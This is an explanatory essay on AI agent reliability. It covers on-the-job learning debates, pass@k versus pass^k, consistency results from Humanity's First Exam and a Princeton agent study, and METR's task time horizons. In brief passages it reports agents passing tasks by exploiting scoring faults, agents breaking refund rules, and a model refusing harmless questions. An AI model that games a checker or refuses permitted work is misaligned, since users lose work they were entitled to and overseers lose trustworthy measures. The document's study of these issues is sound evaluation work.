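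Changing a model's weights during use can help on small problems. In a technique called test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on the few examples in a puzzle before the model answers. An entry using this technique scored 53.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in the 2024 competition. The 2025 winner, which scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, combined it with large amounts of artificial practice data. The program normally discards the adjusted weights after each puzzle, so what the model learns from one puzzle doesn't help it with the next. These results therefore don't show whether a model could accumulate such gains for a year without losing its older skills.

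### Whether missing on-the-job learning keeps people employed

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that the lack of such learning stops AI from replacing workers. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that companies value people less for raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model's abilities stay the same however long someone uses it, and the user can only rewrite its instructions.

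Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the teacher's notes and tries to play the piece without having practiced. No student learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become.

Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help with the podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, which they did at about a "5/10" level. They did improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next ones, but it lost this grasp of Patel's style when the session ended. Summaries did not solve the problem. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary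 left out the reason for it. Patel therefore kept hiring people, and estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also argued that AI companies were paying for special training in how to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if their models were about to learn on the job. One reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, costs less than teaching it separately in every office. Patel accepted this for common tools but thought it missed how much of a job is specific to one workplace. For example, a biologist had described judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody will build a new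 training program for every small task in every laboratory.

The opposing view is that long context windows and good notes are enough, and it has become more plausible since 2025. In his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz was less sceptical than Patel about many of these points. Many office rules are already written down, and new employees also start with a handbook. The saxophone example favours Patel because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to put into words. For work on a computer, though, an agent can save a skill as a program, as Astra did with its maze solver. A program loses much less of the skill than a description does, and other copies of the agent can use it immediately.

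The ARC-AGI-3 results support this reply for tasks with clear rules, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through whole games with compacted memory. They give it little support for preferences that people find hard to put into words. An agent has to recognise a preference before its notes can preserve it, and Mowshowitz finds that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what its user wants.

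In June 2025, Patel put even odds on AI learning white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. Patel (2026) changed that part of the argument in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics in which models are strongest, because it has well-defined problems and measurable results, and companies care more about whether a method works than whether it produces a beautiful theory.

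Patel (2026) has not concluded that models already learn on the job, writing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Patel has changed position on how models will gain this ability. In December 2025, Patel thought it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give it to machines. Patel now thinks that such systems can speed up AI research enough for their successors to overcome this weakness.

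This depends on whether researchers can measure on-the-job learning well enough for machines to optimise it. Cindy Wu objected that defining the right measure is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, which he called a key difference between people and current AI. But Astra had already beaten the human baseline on the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 by September, and Patel still could not use GPT-6 as a video editor. Evidently, a system can do very well on that measure and still lack the ability it was meant to represent. Patel's 2025 forecast contains a more direct, though slow, test, which is to hire an AI editor for six months and see whether it then understands the channel and its audience as well as a person would.

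## Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent that has learned a job may still do it correctly one day and get it wrong the next. Part of this variation comes from randomness in how the model generates text. But even when testers turn that randomness off, as Rabanser and colleagues did where they could, small differences in how a busy server does arithmetic can make two identical runs proceed differently. One attempt is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed over repeated attempts.

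### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two figures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Suppose p is 90% and the system makes four attempts. The chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so pass@4 is 99.99%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, so pass^4 is 65.6%. The same system therefore looks almost perfect or rather poor, depending on which figure its developer publishes.

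Pass@k suits work in which a checker can discard the failures. The retailer has no such checker for refunds, so it needs pass^k.

Testers do not know p, so they have to estimate both figures from a limited number of runs. Kelly and colleagues ran each question in *Humanity's First Exam* n = 6 times, counted the c correct answers, and calculated what a random choice of k runs would contain:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

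pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If five of the six answers are correct, there are 15 ways to choose four answers. Every choice includes a correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices contain only correct answers, so pass^4 is 33%.

### Why failures cluster

Real attempts are seldom independent, because the cause of a failure often remains on the next attempt. For example, if one mug is hidden behind another in a picture, it stays hidden on every attempt. The table compares three imaginary agents that each solve 90% of 100 tasks on a single attempt.

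| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always solves 80 tasks, 50% chance on the other 20 | 90% | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Always solves 90 tasks, never solves the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

As failures become more concentrated on particular tasks, pass@k falls and pass^k rises. An estimate that assumes independence therefore overstates what retries can achieve and understates how often the agent will succeed every time.

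Assuming that repeated attempts are independent can produce a large error. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. The model completed 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The paper also reports that the independence assumption systematically failed in tests on ten open models.

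Clustering also limits the usual remedies, such as running an agent several times and taking the majority answer. This removes occasional slips, but when the agent gets a task wrong on every run, it doesn't correct the error and makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### Elementary questions, sixteen attempts

Researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, the original asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, and a variant asks for the colour of every vowel in a different phrase. The researchers gave the questions to 18 models, which had to answer without tools.

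The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4, they averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Both family measures count sixteen attempts, four at each of the four questions, despite the 4 in their names. Family pass^4 requires all sixteen to be correct. The same five models average about 95.5% for four attempts at a single question, so reading 85.8% as the result of four attempts makes them seem much less consistent than they are.

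Family pass@4 is very easy to satisfy, since one correct answer to any of the four questions is enough. Kelly and colleagues infer from the 100% scores that the best models rarely fail for lack of ability. The scores for individual questions support this less well. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had a pass@1 of 97.8% and a pass@4 of 97.9%, so further attempts hardly helped. It failed about 2% of the questions on almost every attempt.

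The next table compares the published family pass^4 with two calculations. The first assumes that all sixteen attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The second uses each model's measured pass^4 on single questions and assumes only that results on the four questions in a family are independent.

| Model | pass@1 | If all 16 attempts were independent | If only the 4 questions were independent | Measured family pass^4 |
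|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |

The models do far better than they would if their errors were independent, mainly because repeated runs of the same question tend to give the same result. The last two columns have similar values, so a model that fails one question is only slightly more likely to fail others in the same family. Among the best 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had just one question with failures. These models evidently have the general skill, such as naming colours, but something about a particular picture or wording makes them fail.

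Different models often fail on the same question. In one group of four related questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. That question accounted for 78 failed answers, while the other three accounted for 11. A company that uses one model to check another would therefore catch fewer errors than it might expect.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes and was itself one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon labelled the same failures and attributed 72% to visual perception. Some concentration of visual errors was to be expected, since 58% of the questions include images.

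More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its family pass^4 from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. A model can recheck a sum by writing it out again, but if it has misread a picture, it may keep reasoning from the same misreading.

People showed the opposite pattern, scoring highest on the visual questions and lowest on the mathematical ones, where they could use only pen and paper or a plain notepad. Four people answered each original question, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, lower than the best models' pass@1. Nobody asked people to answer a whole family sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

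### Questions that earlier models had failed

The results are a poor measure of how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers selected for questions that models had already failed. They tried each candidate original question four times on each of five models from the spring of 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. Variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models.

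Suppose that writers draft 1,000 easy questions, and that models always answer 950 of them correctly and have an even chance on the other 50. The error rate on the full set is 2.5%. If a filter keeps only the questions missed at least once in twenty attempts, it removes the 950 and keeps practically all of the 50, so the error rate on the resulting benchmark is 50%. Both figures are correct, but someone asking an easy question should expect the 2.5% rate.

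This effect is weaker for the 18 models in the main results, since none of them belonged to the original panel and 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting questions. A newer model may succeed on a picture that an older one failed on. But models often fail on the same questions, so these questions are probably still harder for new models than a random selection would be.

The filter also distorts comparisons over time. GPT-5.5 helped select the questions, so its family pass^4 of 51.7% is unfairly low. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on neither panel, is a better baseline for measuring progress. It scored 54.2%, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

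### How Princeton tested agents

Tests that use short questions give only limited evidence about agents, because agents can do damage before they finish a task. At the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published the most detailed study of repeated agent runs. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

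The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 tasks that require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The τ-bench tasks concern airline bookings and refunds. The researchers used only the 26 that another team had verified, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of dates and data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

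From this they calculated twelve measures, which cover the four parts of reliability. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Part | Measure | Calculation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed | Little improvement |
| | Choice of actions | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs | Fairly high |
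| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs | Clearly lower |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls | Low, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy | Near the maximum |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy | Near the maximum |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy | Large differences between models |
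| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | Clear improvement |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| | Brier score | 1 − average squared gap between confidence and result | Better on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | Clear improvement |
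| | Harm | 1 − average severity when an agent breaks a rule | Mostly low or moderate harm, with rare severe cases |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Over the 24 months it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent has fewer ways to go wrong on τ-bench because it chooses from a fixed set of actions, while a web search can lead to almost any page.

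Agents usually chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. This may not matter to a customer, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

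### Why constant failure counts as consistent

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. If approval is correct, the agent's success rate p is 0.6 and its consistency score for that task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An agent that wrongly refused the request all five times would have p = 0 and a perfect consistency score of (−1)², or 1.

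The researchers accept this because they want a measure that accuracy does not already determine. An agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails unpredictably.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of the results, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. An agent that solves 50.3% scores only 0.55, and the most accurate, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. A weak agent is consistent because it nearly always fails. As it improves, it succeeds on some runs but not others, so its consistency can drop before it rises again.

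This complicates the finding that consistency has barely improved, because comparing scores of 0.80 and 0.85 misses most of what changed. With five runs per task, an agent with 80.0% accuracy and a consistency of 0.85 must have solved at least 60% of its tasks all five times, while the least accurate agent can have done so on at most 16.7%. This share, called pass^5, is closer to what most people mean by reliability.

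The most accurate agent was still far from dependable. A score of 0.85 would result if, on about 23% of tasks, one run in five ended differently from the other four. A customer who tried again after a refusal could therefore often get a different answer.

The consistency figures also differ by version, so readers may want to check which one they have. The preprint's formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so a task solved four times in five scored the same as one solved three times in five. The final paper corrects this, and Princeton has updated the tracker.

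### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

An agent that sometimes fails is much easier to use if it can identify its doubtful answers. Suppose a refund agent reports 80% confidence in each of 100 decisions and gets 80 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help users find the 20 mistakes.

Discrimination measures that kind of help. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* counts a tie as half, so the refund agent scores 0.5, no better than guessing. Suppose another agent also gets 80 decisions right, and reports 60% confidence in each of those and 50% in each wrong one. It is badly calibrated but has perfect discrimination, so the retailer's staff could catch every error by checking the decisions rated 50%.

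Calibration improved clearly in the newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On τ-bench it started low, and even recent agents were often much too confident. Discrimination, the ability to distinguish successes from failures, also improved on τ-bench but remained weak in most models. Ignoring low-confidence answers made the rest more accurate only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. On GAIA, some of the latest models had worse discrimination than older ones.

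The Brier score, which combines the two qualities, can hide this weakness. An agent with 80% accuracy that reports 80% confidence every time has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16, and scores 1 − 0.16, or 0.84. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.81, with a discrimination of 0.54. It would have scored higher by reporting the same confidence on every task. The agent with the highest overall reliability is less accurate, at 74.6%, but its discrimination is 0.75, so its confidence reports would be more useful to someone deciding which results to check.

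These figures depend on asking the agent for a rating. Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity might get better warnings from it, but most customers can't examine it. Rabanser and colleagues chose the method those customers can use.

### Reworded requests and broken rules

Agents coped well when tools timed out or returned errors, and when a database returned data in a new format. They coped less well when requests were reworded to imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, missing words and small mistakes. The agent with the highest overall reliability kept 84% of its normal accuracy on these requests, and other agents kept between 76% and 96%.

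The losses were larger on GAIA. An agent on the web that slightly misreads a request may start with a different search, read different pages and build every later step on the misunderstanding, whereas an airline agent that makes the same mistake still has only a few valid actions to choose from.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the rewordings themselves. In an example from one of the study's stronger settings, the rewording drops the word "checked" from a request that mentions three checked bags, which could change the fee. The main results used a different setting, and the researchers told the model that wrote those versions to preserve all the information. Still, a few losses like this could make an agent look more fragile than it is.

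The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for every model. The paper describes most violations as low or moderate in severity, but in the tracker, nine of the 15 agents have an average severity above 0.5, the weight for a medium violation. These averages cover only the tasks in which an agent broke a rule, so for the best agents they are based on very few cases.

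### What newer models change

The Princeton results come from only two benchmarks, one of them a small sample of 26 airline tasks. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, and a harness with better memory or its own checks might make the same model more consistent. They note that turning off random choices may have made agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. Other flaws in the test environment may have made agents look less reliable. For example, the GAIA harness originally lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so every spreadsheet task failed until the researchers fixed the harness.

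The study's most important limit is the age of its models, which all predate GPT-6. The last ones added, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton found those two no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

*Humanity's First Exam* does include newer models, and it shows faster progress on single questions. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4, which indicates how much a model's answers vary from run to run, was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pass@1 rose from 87.2% to 97.8% across the same three models. On these questions, OpenAI's best model now rarely gives a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, and it repeats most of its remaining errors.

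Other new models have larger gaps. The gap for Claude Fable 5.2 is 3.8 points, and part of its shortfall comes from refusing harmless questions. The exam counts a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for a user who needs an answer, but refusing a question is a different problem from miscounting objects.

Because of this improvement, Princeton's figures may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra. But agents built on that model may be less consistent than the model was on the exam, which allowed no tools and ended after one answer. A refund agent has to look up the order, interpret the policy, calculate the amount and issue the payment, and a different choice at any of those steps can change the result.

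## How long a task an AI agent can finish alone

Processing a refund takes an agent only a few steps, but a software project that would take a person a week gives it hundreds of chances to make a mistake. To measure how agents perform as tasks get longer, the nonprofit METR estimates their time horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need.

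Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. Readers learn little from a score of 60% unless they know the questions, but most people can picture a task that takes an expert two hours. METR observed in a summary for general readers, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. This was a reason to measure length rather than another kind of difficulty.

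### From human times to a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses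 an expert's estimate.

Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs, since an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a fault in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and b are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Replacing the chance of success with p and solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate:

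p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For example, METR estimated in a March analysis that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. A slope of about 0.6 fits both figures. For p = 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or roughly 71 minutes.

Because the slope is so shallow, the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On this curve, Opus 4.6 has a 60% chance of finishing a six-hour task, which is half the length of its 50% horizon, and about a 33% chance of finishing a 40-hour one.

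### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The same formula gives Opus 4.6 a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the horizon falls to 20 seconds. A company that needed 99% success could apparently give this model only tasks that take an expert no longer than that.

The 20-second figure is an extrapolation, and METR's data can't support it. A researcher who helped write the original paper estimated for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's January suite has fewer than 300 in total. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

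The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on short tasks affect its estimated success on very long ones, and vice versa. In METR's March analysis, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR counted every attempt at those tasks as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because the new curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

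METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. Even if that is right, the growth rate doesn't show how long those horizons are now. METR also can't yet tell with much confidence whether the slope of the curve relating success rate to task length differs between models. Of the curves it compared in March, the one that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it gave every model the same slope. On that curve, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for old and new models.

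### What the hours measure

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. METR points out that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task in METR's sense would be debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

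People also shouldn't give an agent every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, especially when the results are hard to check. But the 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes METR's estimate of the model's horizon at the time, 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first third could delegate those with far more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify.

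The human times come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, so an eight-hour task in the suite may take an experienced member of staff much less time.

The figures also apply mainly to software. In follow-up work from 2025, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. By that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon on software would have had a horizon of three to eight minutes on visual computer use. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

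### METR's November 2026 results

The next table gives estimates from the older suite, with the range in which METR is 95% confident that the horizon lies.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
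| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

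The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. METR originally estimated, based on models from 2019 to 2025, that it doubled every seven months, or grew slightly more than threefold a year.

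These results fit the older ones well. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. But METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite, so "a working week" is a rough figure. An agent with that horizon is also far from dependable on week-long tasks. If the slope were still 0.6, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would mean a horizon of about four hours at 80% success.

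METR also added tasks that matter for automating AI research, call for judgement and give no quick sign of whether an answer is good. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation that METR might use in its own work, and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

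The best designs had still improved. A year earlier, METR had rated the models "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Both findings can hold only if the bar is lower than METR's standard for choosing which evaluations to use.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September to assess how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. That test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Two careful people may disagree about how good such an argument is.

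These results support Kapoor and colleagues' view that AI is weaker on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones. They don't show whether the gap is growing, because the evaluation designs also improved over the year and nobody has measured the two kinds of progress on a common scale. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### How far to trust the human times

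Time horizon estimates depend on accurate measures of how long tasks take people. In its January suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its March analysis found that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

Such errors probably make the best models look better than they are, because METR will have overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

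METR's averages leave out people who failed, which causes an error in the opposite direction. Giving up after six hours suggests that the task may take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

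The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR's workers take twice as long as they should on every task, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Such an error would matter more for recent models, because their horizons depend on long tasks, and METR mostly estimated how long those take.

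The same proportional increase in human time may also add different amounts of difficulty at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost as METR's curve assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

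That could explain part of the rapid growth from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can't explain the growth since then, because every later model in the table was already above the flat stretch.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although many of the tasks were the same.

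Transformer's *Against the METR graph* suggests that models may have seen some of the tasks in training. It estimates that about a third of the tasks from HCAST, one of METR's main sources, had solutions in places that training data could include. METR tested a narrower version of this concern by removing every task it knew to be public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

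Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public tasks about improving machine learning systems. METR considers the scores on these tasks legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on them and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. Even so, these few tasks added nearly five hours to the horizon.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

One simple explanation is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model, a constant failure rate, in 2025. It works like radioactive decay. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks should complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks:

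chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5). The table compares this model with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, using the slope of 0.6 that fits Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
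| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

At a 99% success rate, the two curves give time horizons that differ by a factor of about 30, so the result depends mostly on which curve the researcher chooses.

At 80% there are data to compare them with, and Opus 4.6's horizon of little more than an hour is far below the 3 hours 51 minutes that a constant rate predicts. The model fails too many short tasks, given how many long ones it completes. This suggests that the failure rate is high at first and then declines. A Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machines survive, can describe this by adding one number, k:

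chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, k is about 0.5, and the failure rate halves each time the task length quadruples. Gus Hamilton examined how well such a curve fits METR's data, and METR found in its own comparison that the curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve.

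How steeply the rate declines is uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks. If those failures are counted as successes, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is much closer to Ord's ratio of 0.32.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a declining failure rate even if the agent didn't settle into long tasks or learn to recover from its mistakes. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant 50% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant 50% chance of one in every 20 hours. In the first hour, the agent fails on 27% of all the tasks. In the second, it fails on 19% of those that remain, and in the tenth on only 3.5%, because by then it has already failed nearly all the hard ones.

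GPT-5's results make the mixture explanation plausible, since tasks of similar length included many that it always completed and many that it never completed. METR's curve can't distinguish between the two explanations because it compares tasks of different lengths and does not track an agent's risk of failure through a single task.

Researchers can separate the effect of a task's length from that of its difficulty by making the same task longer while keeping each step equally hard. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle allows this because extra discs add moves without changing the method. Reasoning models failed on the larger versions of the puzzle that Apple tested. Those failures can't have come from a mixture of different tasks, though output limits explain some of them.

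Meyerson and colleagues' system later completed the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle without an error. For a 50% chance of doing that, a system has to get fewer than one move in 1.5 million wrong. A small model achieved it because each move was decided by a vote among several calls to the model, which stopped errors from accumulating. How long a task a system can finish therefore depends on both how often it makes errors and how well it catches them.

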